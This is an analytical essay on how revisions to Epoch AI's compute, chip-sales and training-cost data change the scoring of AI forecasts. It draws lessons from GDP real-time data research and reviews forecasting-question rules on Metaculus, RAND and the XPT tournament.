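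Sales growth did slow, but well before the headline estimates changed. In the January table, quarterly sales grew 5.9x from the end of 2022 to the end of 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went into mass production, and about 2.7x/year after that. The 3.3x rate averaged both periods. The later fit starts in 2024, so it excludes the fast year. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024. This further slowdown isn't statistically significant, and it may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not yet contributed to the company's reported sales by July 2026. Broadcom's TPU shipments have since doubled in a single quarter, to two million H100-equivalents, so the next data release could well show faster growth.

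The earlier rise from 2.3x to 3.3x isn't good evidence of acceleration either. For the 2.3x series, Epoch AI took the mix of chip types from a dataset of known computer clusters and scaled it up to match Nvidia's data center revenue. It assumed that chips were first used three months after sale and lasted five years on average. The rate stayed between 2.3x and 2.4x per year when it instead assumed a delay of one or six months, or an average lifespan of three or nine years.

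The choice of method has a much larger effect on single years. In the older series, the installed base of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100's generation, had the computing power of about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2023. According to the newer sales data, Nvidia had by then sold over a million H100s and close variants. A year later, the figures were about 3.0 million and 3.7 million, so the older series grew 6.5x and the newer one 3.6x. Installation delays explain part of the gap, since Epoch AI aims to count delivered chips that are ready to install or use, even if they aren't online yet. But much of it seems to come from using known clusters to infer which chips Nvidia sold in each quarter.

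### Supercomputers

The cluster dataset has the weakest coverage of any series here. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. Its researchers found about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 by running automated web searches, checking existing lists and looking up each system by hand. They fitted their main trend to the 57 systems that ranked in the top 10 when they began operating. The computing speed of those systems grew 2.5x per year, with a 90% interval of 2.4x to 2.7x.

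Low coverage doesn't bias the slope if the missing systems resemble the known ones and the covered share stays constant. If the share had risen from 10% to 20% over six years, total capacity would have appeared to grow 12% a year faster than it did. The accuracy of a top-10 list depends on whether the dataset includes the largest systems. The dataset included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. It had few of Google's TPU systems, because Google uses them internally and rarely publicizes them.

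The estimated growth rate also depends on the start date. The researchers found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were far above the later trend, but they left the years before 2019 out of the fit because the data were too thin. They couldn't tell whether those machines were the largest until 2021 or whether the dataset was missing others. Adding older systems to the dataset could settle this, and finding more large ones from 2019 and 2020 would raise the start of the trend line and lower the growth rate. Comparing only the leading systems already gives a lower rate of about 1.9x/year, since xAI's Colossus in March 2025 was over 50 times as fast as Summit, the leader in January 2019.

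Epoch AI reports in a newer series that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x/year. The supercomputer paper found a doubling time of nine months. The newer series tracks only the record, counts whole data centers and starts near the launch of Colossus, so the difference in rates alone doesn't show that growth sped up.

### Training costs

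The published growth rate for training costs has risen from 2.4x to 3.5x per year, which compounds to a 6.6-fold difference over five years. The lower rate comes from the 2024 cost paper, which used 45 models in the running top 10 from October 2015 to the end of 2023. Its 95% interval is 2.0x to 3.1x, which excludes the new rate. Epoch AI's dashboard gives the 3.5x figure without a reason for the change or a description of the models used to estimate it.

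A change in coverage could account for much of the difference between the old and new rates of cost growth. The dashboard's compute trend covers frontier language models since 2020 and shows compute growing 5x/year, while performance per dollar has grown 1.49x/year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4x/year, close to the published figure. If Epoch AI used the same language models for costs, the new rate leaves out the other kinds of models and the earlier years that the old one included.

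The 2024 paper's results also depended on which models it included. Excluding models trained on TPUs, whose costs are harder to estimate because Google doesn't sell the chips, left only 23 models and raised the estimated growth rate in costs from 2.4x to 2.9x per year. Using cloud rental prices instead of the cost of owning the hardware gave a rate of 2.6x per year, although it roughly doubled the cost estimates for individual models.

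If training costs had grown 3.5x/year from the paper's estimate for GPT-4, the first $1 billion training run would have come in the autumn of 2025, about a year earlier than at 2.4x/year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 (July 2025) cost $500 million, which implies growth of about 3.0x/year since GPT-4. That is roughly halfway between the two published rates, although the estimates for the two models may not count the same expenses.

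## Which version of the data a forecast should be scored against

When Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 shipments from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, a forecast of 2.4 million would have gone from 4% too low to 71% too high.

Economists have the same problem with GDP. The US government revises its figure for a typical quarter about ten times, according to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026). In *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, Croushore (2005) tracks the growth rate for the first quarter of 1977 through 108 vintages of the data. The government first estimated it at 5.2% a year, raised it to as much as 9.6% by the early 1980s, and had lowered it to 4.9% by 2004. A forecast of 5% would have looked accurate in 1977 and 2004 but far too low in 1982.

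### What economists found when they kept the old data

Croushore and Stark built their real-time data set at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in response to a dispute about forecasting skill. Economists with new models claimed to beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of private-sector economists, but they had tested their models on revised data that its participants never had. Croushore and Stark therefore reconstructed the data a forecaster could have seen in the middle of each quarter since November 1965. Collecting the data took eight years, partly because old publications often omitted the dates of revisions.

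Stark and Croushore (2002) showed in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists* that testing a model on revised data can make its errors look deceptively small. An extreme case is the index of leading indicators, which the US Commerce Department published to help predict recessions. In September 1974, ten months into a recession, the index was still rising. The department later changed how it built the index, and the 1989 version predicts that recession well.

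Even when a forecast uses only the data available at the time, the evaluator has to choose which version of the outcome to score it against. Croushore and Stark scored one set of output growth forecasts from a simple statistical model against three versions. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 2.38 percentage points against the data available in August 1999, 2.67 against figures published a year after the forecast period, and 2.80 against the last figures before each comprehensive revision.

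Forecasts can look less accurate when scored against later data than against the first release. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, found that the survey's typical error for current-quarter GDP growth was 1.40 percentage points against the first release and 1.87 against the figure published nine quarters later. For inflation, the error stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 whichever version Stark used.

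The choice can also change which forecaster comes out ahead. van Dijk, Franses and Ravazzolo (2007), in *Evaluating Real-Time Forecasts in Real-Time*, compared the survey with the Greenbook, the Federal Reserve staff's own forecast, over 72 quarters from 1984 to 2001:

| GDP growth figure used as the outcome | Greenbook, average squared error | Survey, average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 2.01 | 2.05 |
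| Second release | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| Three years later, or the last figure before a major revision | 4.25 | 3.96 |

The Greenbook is ahead on early data but behind by about 7% on revised data. These gaps are small, and van Dijk and colleagues don't test whether they could be due to chance. Stark found that the survey mostly kept its lead over simple statistical models when the data vintage changed, although the lead often shrank. Revisions therefore seem to affect forecasters' measured accuracy more than their ranking, unless two forecasters are nearly tied.

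It also matters whether the forecast is of a level or a growth rate. In a study of American output cited in Croushore's 2005 review, using real-time data instead of revised data quadrupled the variance of forecast errors for levels but changed it by only about 5% for growth rates. A correction that multiplies every value by the same factor changes the level but not the growth rate. The Trainium2 correction was probably close to this case.

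### News or noise

Whether a forecaster should have anticipated a revision depends on the kind of revision. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) distinguishes two extreme cases. The revision is r = L − E, where E is the early figure and L is the later one.

If revisions are noise, the early figure is a poor measurement of the later one:

E = L + e

where e is an error unrelated to L. The revision removes the error, so r = −e. Unusually high early figures tend to contain positive errors, and the agency will tend to revise them down. The early figure therefore helps to predict the revision.

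If revisions are news, the early figure is an efficient forecast, meaning that it already reflects everything known at the time:

L = E + v

where v is new information unrelated to E. Now r = v, and nothing available at the time of the early figure predicts the revision.

Economists distinguish noise from news by checking what the revision correlates with. If the revision removes noise, it is correlated with the early figure but not the later one, and the reverse is true if it adds news. Economists can also compare how much the figures vary, because noise makes early figures vary more than later ones, while early figures that are efficient forecasts vary less.

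Suppose that true growth averages 3% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the early figure's error has a standard deviation of 2 points. If revisions are noise, the expected revision moves the early figure 20% of the way back to the average, because 2² ÷ (4² + 2²) = 0.2. An early figure of 8% is 5 points above average, so the best guess for the final figure is 7%. If revisions are news, the best guess is still 8%.

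Mankiw and Shapiro applied these checks to estimates of American output for 1976 to 1982. The standard deviation of real growth rose from 3.8 points in the earliest estimates to 4.6 in the final ones, as expected if revisions are news. Earlier estimates, interest rates and stock prices predicted none of the revisions except a small one between the second and third months after a quarter began to close. Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the figures, produced efficient forecasts.

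An efficient forecast can still be inaccurate. When the estimate published 15 days after the quarter showed no growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would show growth above 2%.

Revisions to the money supply looked more like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that BEA staff use judgment to adjust their figures before release, whereas the Federal Reserve may be reluctant to do the same for a quantity it also controls. Later research on other series has had mixed results, and van Dijk and colleagues conclude that revisions to most series contain both news and noise.

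Epoch AI's check of benchmark imputation allows a rough version of the test for AI data, because it produced seven estimates for models whose actual compute was known. Here the estimate serves as the early figure and the actual value as the later one, both in logarithms. The correction has a correlation of −0.34 with the estimate and 0.16 with the actual value. The estimates also vary slightly more than the actual values and are about 1.4 times too high on average (in log terms). These results suggest noise, but seven estimates are far too few to rule out chance.

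### Four candidates for the truth

In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2026) lists six versions of a GDP figure that researchers could score a forecast against, and argues that none is the right one because revisions may never end. For AI data, the main options are the first release, the figure after a fixed delay, the last figure before a redefinition, and the latest figure.

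Scoring against the first release gives a result soonest, and no later revision can change the score. It suits people who have to react to the announcement, such as investors. But it rewards forecasters for predicting what the tracker will publish, including its mistakes. Someone who had correctly doubted the old Trainium2 estimate would have scored worse than someone who repeated it. A forecaster can exploit this by studying the tracker's habits instead of the industry, or by sending the tracker evidence that favors the forecast. The first release is least reliable for recent growth rates, which late entries can change a lot.

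Scoring each forecast against the data available after a fixed delay gives corrections the same amount of time to arrive for every forecast, and so rewards forecasters who anticipate them. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) uses the second available estimate of GDP, and acknowledges that a major revision can still introduce a break in the data. An evaluator could cheat by trying several delays and reporting only the most favorable. For AI data, a company that knows the cutoff could also keep its compute figures out of the scoring by publishing them the day after.

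Evaluators can prevent some of this by naming the exact release in advance. The *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, at least identifies the release it used, taking its economic outcomes from figures that the statistics office published on 12 February 2026. The foreword to another edition describes such figures as "a relatively early draft of economic history", so a forecast that looks accurate now may not later.

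The last figure before a redefinition includes most corrections while still measuring what the forecaster set out to predict. Its main drawback is the wait, which for GDP can be five years. A forecast made just before a redefinition also gets much less time for corrections to the data than one made just after the previous redefinition. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a redefinition, and a forecaster who dislikes a correction has a reason to call it a redefinition. People could argue, for example, over whether leaving out AlphaGo Zero's self-play games fixes an error or changes the definition.

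Scoring against the latest figure rewards forecasts that were right about the world, as far as anyone now knows. But it makes every score provisional, and an evaluator can wait for a favorable vintage, as the figures for 1977 show. It also mixes definitions, because the quantity being forecast may have been redefined several times since a forecast made ten years ago but not since one made last year. When an organization both publishes projections and maintains the data used to score them, as Epoch AI does, its later choices about the data can also affect its own record.

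People who can't wait for revised data could try to predict it. Van Dijk and colleagues estimated final GDP growth from the first release, earlier revisions and financial data, then scored forecasts against that estimate. The survey came out slightly ahead, as it did when scored against the final figures. Their model worked much better when they let the relationship between early and final figures change over time. Predicting revisions to a tracker that often changes its methods would require the same flexibility, but there would be far fewer past revisions to base the predictions on.

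The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* gives five versions of the outcome for each variable, so readers can see whether a result depends on the version. This approach doesn't help when a forecasting question must have one answer.

### What a forecaster should answer for

Forecasters have the best case for not being scored against revised data when the revision changes the definition of what they were predicting. In early 1996, the BEA changed how it weighted the components of GDP. Until then, forecasters had kept predicting growth by the old method, even for periods that the BEA would report only by the new one. They had little choice, because the BEA had not yet published past figures on the new basis.

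Epoch AI's switch to the running top 10 had a similar effect. A forecast of 3.7x/year growth would have been exactly right under the old rule but far too low under the new one, which gives 5.3x/year. Scoring that forecast against the new rule would penalize the forecaster for answering the question people were asking at the time.

A poor measurement is different, because a careful analyst can doubt it. For example, Epoch AI's imputed value for GPT-4.5 was below the whole range implied by its own estimate of the chips OpenAI used. A forecaster who knew both and still extrapolated from the imputed value would be partly to blame for the resulting error. So would anyone who put a narrow interval around a forecast based on an entry Epoch AI marks as speculative.

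The distinction between news and noise gives a rough standard for this kind of blame. If the revision could have been predicted from evidence available at the time, the forecaster should have allowed for it. Otherwise the forecaster was unlucky, like someone who failed to foresee a new data center. The resulting error should still count in the score, since forecasters can allow for bad luck with wider intervals, but a single such error is weak evidence about skill, especially when every forecaster relied on the same entry.

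Croushore and Stark see a case for scoring forecasts against either early or late figures. Forecasters arguably shouldn't have to predict changes in method, which favors data from soon after the forecast, but one could also expect a good forecast to hold up until the next comprehensive revision. The second standard seems fairer for AI data, because scoring against early figures penalizes forecasters who rightly doubt them. If a tracker's early estimates are typically 1.4 times too high, a forecaster who corrects for this will score worse than one who copies them.

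Some would object that forecasts should be scored only against the best current estimate. A government that planned its regulation around a compute forecast needs to know whether the forecast was right, whatever definition the forecaster had in mind. New definitions are also often improvements. Croushore considers the post-1996 GDP figures better than the old ones, whose growth rates depended on an arbitrary choice of base year. On this view, scoring forecasts under the old definition gives forecasters credit for predicting a bad measure.

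This is a good reason to use the latest data when judging whether a forecast was useful, but a weaker reason to use a new definition when grading the forecaster. Corrected compute values improve the estimate of the original quantity, but a growth rate for the top five models is no better as an estimate of growth in the top ten, because it measures something else.

The two views are compatible when someone can apply the original definition to the latest data. Mankiw and Shapiro could do this because the BEA maintained series with consistent definitions. Epoch AI did the same in 2024 by applying the old rule for large models to its new database. Under this approach, a forecaster's score reflects corrections to the entries but not changes to the rule. When nobody can reconstruct the old definition, the next best choice is the last figure from before the change.

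### Where the comparison with GDP breaks down

GDP revisions follow a schedule. The BEA publishes an advance estimate about a month after the quarter ends, then second and third estimates over the next two months. It usually makes annual revisions in July and comprehensive ones about every five years. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) can reconstruct what policymakers knew at each point because the Philadelphia Fed's data set preserves each of these versions.

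Epoch AI can change its database on any day. A model's "first release" would be the first compute value entered for it, which might appear days or more than a year after the model came out. The last figure before a redefinition is hard to find when nobody has published the date of the change, as with the switch from ten frontier models to five. Unless someone saved a copy of the database at the time, an evaluator may be unable to recover either figure.

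BEA staff can replace early guesses with results from censuses, business surveys and tax returns, whereas AI developers mostly choose whether to disclose their training compute, and that choice can depend on the number itself. Suppose a tracker's estimates are too high as often as they are too low, but developers correct only the ones that are too high. Every revision would then be downward, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the tracker had a predictable bias.

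The same problem limits any test of whether revisions are news or noise. Mankiw and Shapiro had an early and a final figure for every quarter. For AI models, comparing early and final figures is possible only where the developer has disclosed enough, which excludes most of the closed models whose compute Epoch AI has to infer.

Some AI figures may never become final. Van Dijk and colleagues treat a GDP figure as final after about three years, unless a major revision comes first. GPT-4's compute estimate still depends on secondhand reports more than three years after the model's release. The estimate has barely changed since 2024, but only because no better evidence has appeared, so waiting longer hasn't made it a better basis for scoring forecasts. Forecasts of 1 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP both fall within the entry's 90% interval, so we can't tell from the evidence which was closer to the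 truth.

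## Scoring a compute forecast in practice

In May 2024, Epoch AI recommended 4–5x/year as a baseline for future growth in training compute. It gave no date or amount, so scoring the forecast requires choosing a starting model and a date to check. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, is the natural starting point because it was the largest known model when Epoch AI made the forecast. xAI released Grok 4 1.59 years after Gemini 1.0 Ultra. In that time, compute grows 9.1-fold at 4x/year and 12.9-fold at 5x/year, so the forecast for Grok 4's release date is 4.5–6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within that range.

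### The choice of date and starting value

The same forecast does much worse on some other dates:

| Date | Forecast at 4–5x/year (FLOP) | Largest known model | Listed compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | 2.5–3.2 × 10²⁶ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 17 February 2025 | 2.6–3.5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 9 July 2025 | 4.5–6.5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 September 2026 | 2.2–4.1 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

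The forecast was five to six times too high at the end of January 2025 and right less than three weeks later, when xAI released Grok 3. Because the record for training compute rises in jumps while the forecast rises smoothly, checking only on days when a model breaks the record makes a forecast that is too high at other times look more accurate than it is. By September 2026 the forecast was four to eight times too high again, although developers may have trained larger models without disclosing their compute.

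The result also depends on the disputed estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Correcting the mismatch between Epoch AI's description and its code would raise the hardware estimate to 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With that starting value, growth to Grok 4 falls from 4.3x to 2.8x per year. The forecast for July 2025 becomes 0.9–1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is too high by a factor of about 2 to 2.5.

If Grok 4's entry is correct, the 4–5x forecast succeeds only if Gemini 1.0 Ultra used between 3.9 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The uncertainty in the Gemini estimate is much wider than that range.

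A revision can also change which of two forecasters did better. Suppose one predicted growth of 4.5x/year from Gemini and the other 3x/year. With Gemini at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, their forecasts for Grok 4 are 5.5 × 10²⁶ and 2.9 × 10²⁶, so the 4.5x forecaster wins easily. With Gemini at 1 × 10²⁶, both forecasts double and the 3x forecaster wins. Raising the Gemini estimate by 26% would be enough to change the winner.

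### Epoch AI's own test

Epoch AI tested the same growth range against past models, starting from GPT-3. The range matched GPT-4. It also matches Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for which the range gives 4–8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Doubling Gemini's entry to 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP raises estimated growth between GPT-3 and Gemini from 4.2x to 5.1x/year, just above the forecast range. The estimate rises because Gemini is at the end of this period. The same change would lower estimated growth after December 2023, where Gemini is at the start.

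The change is smaller in Epoch AI's test because the test covers 3.5 years instead of 1.6. The test also starts from a model whose developer published enough to calculate its compute. But the data behind the 4–5x range already included GPT-4 and Gemini. The Grok 4 forecast is a stronger test in that respect because Grok 4 didn't exist yet.

The two growth rates fitted to data from before GPT-3, 3.2x and 6.9x per year, project 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for December 2023. That range includes both values for Gemini's compute, but its upper end is 15 times its lower end. Scoring forecasts only as right or wrong would give this range the same score as a narrower one that was also right.

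Epoch AI has also tested its projections of how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. It fitted the projection to data up to 2022 and compared the results with the number of new models in 2024 at four high thresholds. The projection was off by 5 models on average, or by 8.5 when fitted to data up to 2019. These tests apparently split a recent version of the database by release date. If so, they used models and estimates that a forecaster in 2019 or 2022 didn't have. Stark and Croushore found the same problem in tests of economic models.

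### The noise floor

Even a perfect forecast of a model's true compute will usually differ from the estimate in the database. To see by how much, let f be the logarithm of the forecast, y the logarithm of the estimate and x the logarithm of the true value, all in base 10. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be above or below the estimate:

x = y + u

where u has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The squared error of the forecast is then

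(f − x)² = (f − y)² − 2(f − y)u + u²

The middle term averages out to zero and u² averages σ², which leaves

expected squared error = (f − y)² + σ²

A forecast that matches the database exactly still has an expected squared error of σ² against the truth, which is the noise floor. If the database estimate is a noisy measurement of the truth, a forecast that matches the truth exactly also has an expected squared error of σ² against the database.

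Epoch AI defines its confidence labels as 90% intervals, so they can be used to calculate σ. If the errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, 90% of them fall within 1.645σ of zero. An interval of 3x either way is ±0.48 OOM, so σ is 0.48 ÷ 1.645 = 0.29 OOM.

Growth between two models adds the uncertainty of both. If the estimates are T years apart and have independent errors, the measured growth rate in OOM/year has a standard error of

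σ√2 ÷ T

Over the 1.59 years from Gemini to Grok 4, and over five years, that gives:

| Label on both models | σ | Error in growth, 1.59 years | Error in growth, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (3x either way) | 0.29 OOM | 0.26 OOM/year | 0.08 OOM/year |
| Likely (10x either way) | 0.61 OOM | 0.54 OOM/year | 0.17 OOM/year |
| Speculative (31x either way) | 0.91 OOM | 0.81 OOM/year | 0.26 OOM/year |

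The difference between 4x and 5x/year is only 0.10 OOM/year. Even if both Gemini and Grok 4 had the "Confident" label, the 90% interval for compute growth between them would run from 1.6x to 11x/year. Two models with that label would have to be more than eight years apart for the standard error of the growth rate to fall to half the difference between 4x and 5x/year.

The listed values favor the 4.5x forecast over the 3x forecast. Even if both entries were labeled "Confident", there would be about a 40% chance that the true growth was closer to 3x. Gemini's entry is actually labeled "Speculative", so the result is even less certain.

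This calculation could overstate the noise. Epoch AI's label describes the least certain of a model's listed values, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests. Errors that two estimates share also cancel out in a growth rate. Estimates for two models from the same developer might rely on the same assumption about utilization, for example. If the errors have correlation ρ, the standard error becomes σ√(2(1 − ρ)) ÷ T, which is zero when ρ is 1. Gemini and Grok 4 come from different companies that use different chips, so their errors are probably only weakly correlated.

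### Questions about the largest training run

In January 2021, the forecasting platform Metaculus opened a group of questions, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, about the record for AI experiments by each of several dates. (A petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) Taken literally, "ever used" includes secret and failed runs, so the answer may never become public.

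Metaculus resolved three of these questions at 321,000, 31,700 and 13,500 petaFLOPS-days, or about 2.8 × 10²⁵, 2.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Only 2.7 × 10²⁴ matches a record in Epoch AI's current table, where it belongs to Minerva. The table's record skips the other two values, jumping from 3.7 × 10²³ to 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in September 2021 and from 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 5.0 × 10²⁵ in December 2023.

The median forecast for the question that resolved at 13,500 petaFLOPS-days was about 17,000, or 26% too high. If the question's date fell between September 2021 and April 2022, the record in today's table is FLAN 137B, at about 23,100, which would make the same forecast 27% too low. The middle half of the forecast distribution ran from 7,700 to 37,300, which includes both outcomes.

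Metaculus has since asked for the "highest estimated computation" in large training runs. That question is much easier to resolve because the answer is a published estimate. But forecasters have to predict how researchers will estimate compute as well as how much developers will use.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about spending instead of FLOP in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasters had to predict the compute cost of the biggest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that unreleased models counted. If there was no authoritative source, a panel of experts would decide the answer.

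Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting, gave a median forecast of $35 million for 2024, and the experts gave $60 million. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, Hadshar compared these with Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million for 2023. By that estimate, the superforecasters' figure was already too low, since later runs could only raise the maximum. But Epoch AI's 2024 cost paper estimated that GPT-4 cost only $40 million. On that figure alone, the superforecasters would have been closer than the experts.

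The accounting matters less for the final verdict because costs kept rising. One date in Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year* resolved at $178 million. Even if a different cost method halved that figure, the result would still be well above both medians. Training runs for models released in early 2025, such as GPT-4.5, could also count towards the tournament's 2024 question if they finished by the end of that year.

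Older compute estimates influenced the forecasts themselves. One team argued that training costs had barely risen, since AlphaZero and PaLM had cost similar amounts. This comparison probably included the cost of AlphaZero's self-play games. A forecaster who counted only network updates would have started from a much lower cost for AlphaZero and seen much faster growth.

Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would recognize a training run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP before 2026. The community gave this a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump had that day revoked the executive order requiring developers to report runs of that size. Grok 3 came out four weeks later, trained with an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecasters received no credit, although they seem to have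 been right about the compute.

Newer questions have more detailed rules. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks about runs of at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, with separate answers for US and other developers. The main rules are:

| Issue | Rule |
|---|---|
| Source | A developer's statement takes precedence over Epoch AI's estimate |
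| Undisclosed compute | Administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate |
| Uncertain estimate | Epoch AI's confidence label makes no difference |
| Date | The model's publication date must be before June 2027 |
| Epoch AI stops publishing estimates | Administrators consult experts or other research organizations |
| A model from before the question opened turns out to have used 10²⁷ FLOP | The question becomes void |

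These rules address most of the problems with the earlier questions, but they set no deadline for Epoch AI's estimate. More than a year after GPT-5's release, Epoch AI still hasn't published a value for it, so administrators could wait a long time. The rules also don't cover revisions made after the question has resolved. And although the title refers to training, a run that finishes in May 2027 counts only if the developer publishes the model by the end of that month.

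Ignoring the confidence label makes the question easier to resolve but less informative. If Epoch AI listed a model at 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the "Speculative" label, the question would resolve as "yes", although the chance that the model really passed 10²⁷ FLOP would be only about 52%.

The rule about older models could affect Grok 4, which came out two months before the question opened. If its entry of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has an error of 3x either way, there is about a 15% chance that the model used more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Proof that it did would void the question, even if several later models had also passed the threshold.

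If the largest training run had grown 4–5x per year after Grok 4, it would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025. But Grok 4 was still the largest known run in September 2026. How the forecast question resolves therefore depends heavily on whether developers disclose their compute or give Epoch AI enough evidence to estimate it.

A market on the platform Manifold handles revisions differently. Forecasters estimate how much compute went into a system that meets Anthropic's criteria for its ASL-3 safety level. According to Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training*, the market resolves after the first credible report, so later corrections don't count. If people disagree about the method, the organizer plans to follow Epoch AI's latest report at that time, so any new definition would apply even to forecasts made under the old one.

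### Better rules and their costs

A forecasting question should name the exact page, field and date that will decide it. If it names only Epoch AI, a question about whether GPT-4.5 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP would resolve as "no" under one of Epoch's two published lists and "yes" under the other. The question also needs a backup source in case the page disappears.

Forecasters can save a copy of the database when they make a forecast and another when it resolves, then compare the two to see whether an apparent miss came from new models or from changes to old entries. This takes little effort, and Epoch AI's license lets anyone copy and share the data with attribution. Epoch AI compared its own database with a year-old copy to investigate an apparent fall in the number of notable models since 2021. The fall began earlier in the old copy, which suggests that late additions explain at least part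 of it.

The question should also state which models count. Kumar and Manning's forecast of model counts quoted the criteria for the notable list, including the threshold of 1,000 citations, so an evaluator can still apply the original test after Epoch AI's change to 5,000. To do so, the evaluator has to check models that the current list leaves out.

Forecasting growth and the level of compute separately makes it easier to see what a revision has changed. Here is how the forecast for July 2025 would score if the level forecast stayed at 4.5–6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

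| Revision | Growth from Gemini to Grok 4 | 4–5x/year growth forecast | Level forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3x/year | Right | Right |
| Gemini doubles | 2.8x/year | Too high | Right |
| Grok 4 doubles | 6.6x/year | Too low | Too low |
| Both double | 4.3x/year | Right | Too low |

The scores for level and growth can disagree, so anyone who needs to pick the best forecast has to decide in advance which score counts. People who plan data centers may care more about the level, while someone testing whether a trend has continued would choose growth.

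Scoring against a distribution takes the uncertainty in the database into account. Suppose two forecasters both center their forecasts on Epoch AI's exact estimate, but one gives a 90% interval of 1.5x either way and the other gives 3x. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that a forecaster gave to the outcome, and higher is better. For a normal forecast with center m and standard deviation s, its expected value is

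−ln(s√(2π)) − ((m − y)² + σ²) ÷ (2s²)

If the evaluator treats the estimate as exact, σ is zero and the narrow forecast wins, 1.3 to 0.3. If the estimate is labeled "Confident", σ is 0.29 and the wide forecast wins, −0.2 to −2.4. The second result is fairer, because nobody knew the true value precisely enough to justify the narrow interval. But this method relies on the tracker's intervals being accurate, and no one can check them for models whose compute stays secret.

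A forecasting question about undisclosed models can have a deadline and accept upper and lower limits instead of exact values. Epoch AI's judgment that a model used more than 10²⁵ FLOP can resolve a question about that threshold, but not one about a higher threshold. For example, Epoch AI projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, but its table of models with compute values, which ends in September 2025, has only three. Many large models from 2025 have no compute value, so three is a minimum, and it would be unfair to score the projection as if three were the full count.

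Evaluators can also score a forecast on several vintages of the data and compare it with simple alternatives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament beat neither a forecast of no change nor a simple extrapolation of the trend. The results so far cover 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

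For Grok 4, a forecast of no change from Gemini is 1 OOM too low, while the trend forecast of 4.5x/year growth is off by 0.04 OOM. If Gemini's entry doubles, the no-change error falls to 0.70 OOM and the trend error rises to 0.34 OOM. The trend forecast still beats no change, but it no longer beats the 3x forecast. Reporting both vintages shows which conclusions depend on the revision. An evaluator should still choose the main vintage in advance, to avoid picking the most favorable one later.

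Voiding a question after a redefinition protects forecasters from changes they couldn't have foreseen, but it also discards their forecasts. If trackers tend to change definitions when old trends stop making sense, the voided questions will often be the hardest to forecast, and the remaining scores will look too good. The question could instead be resolved using the old definition, and voided only if nobody can reconstruct it.
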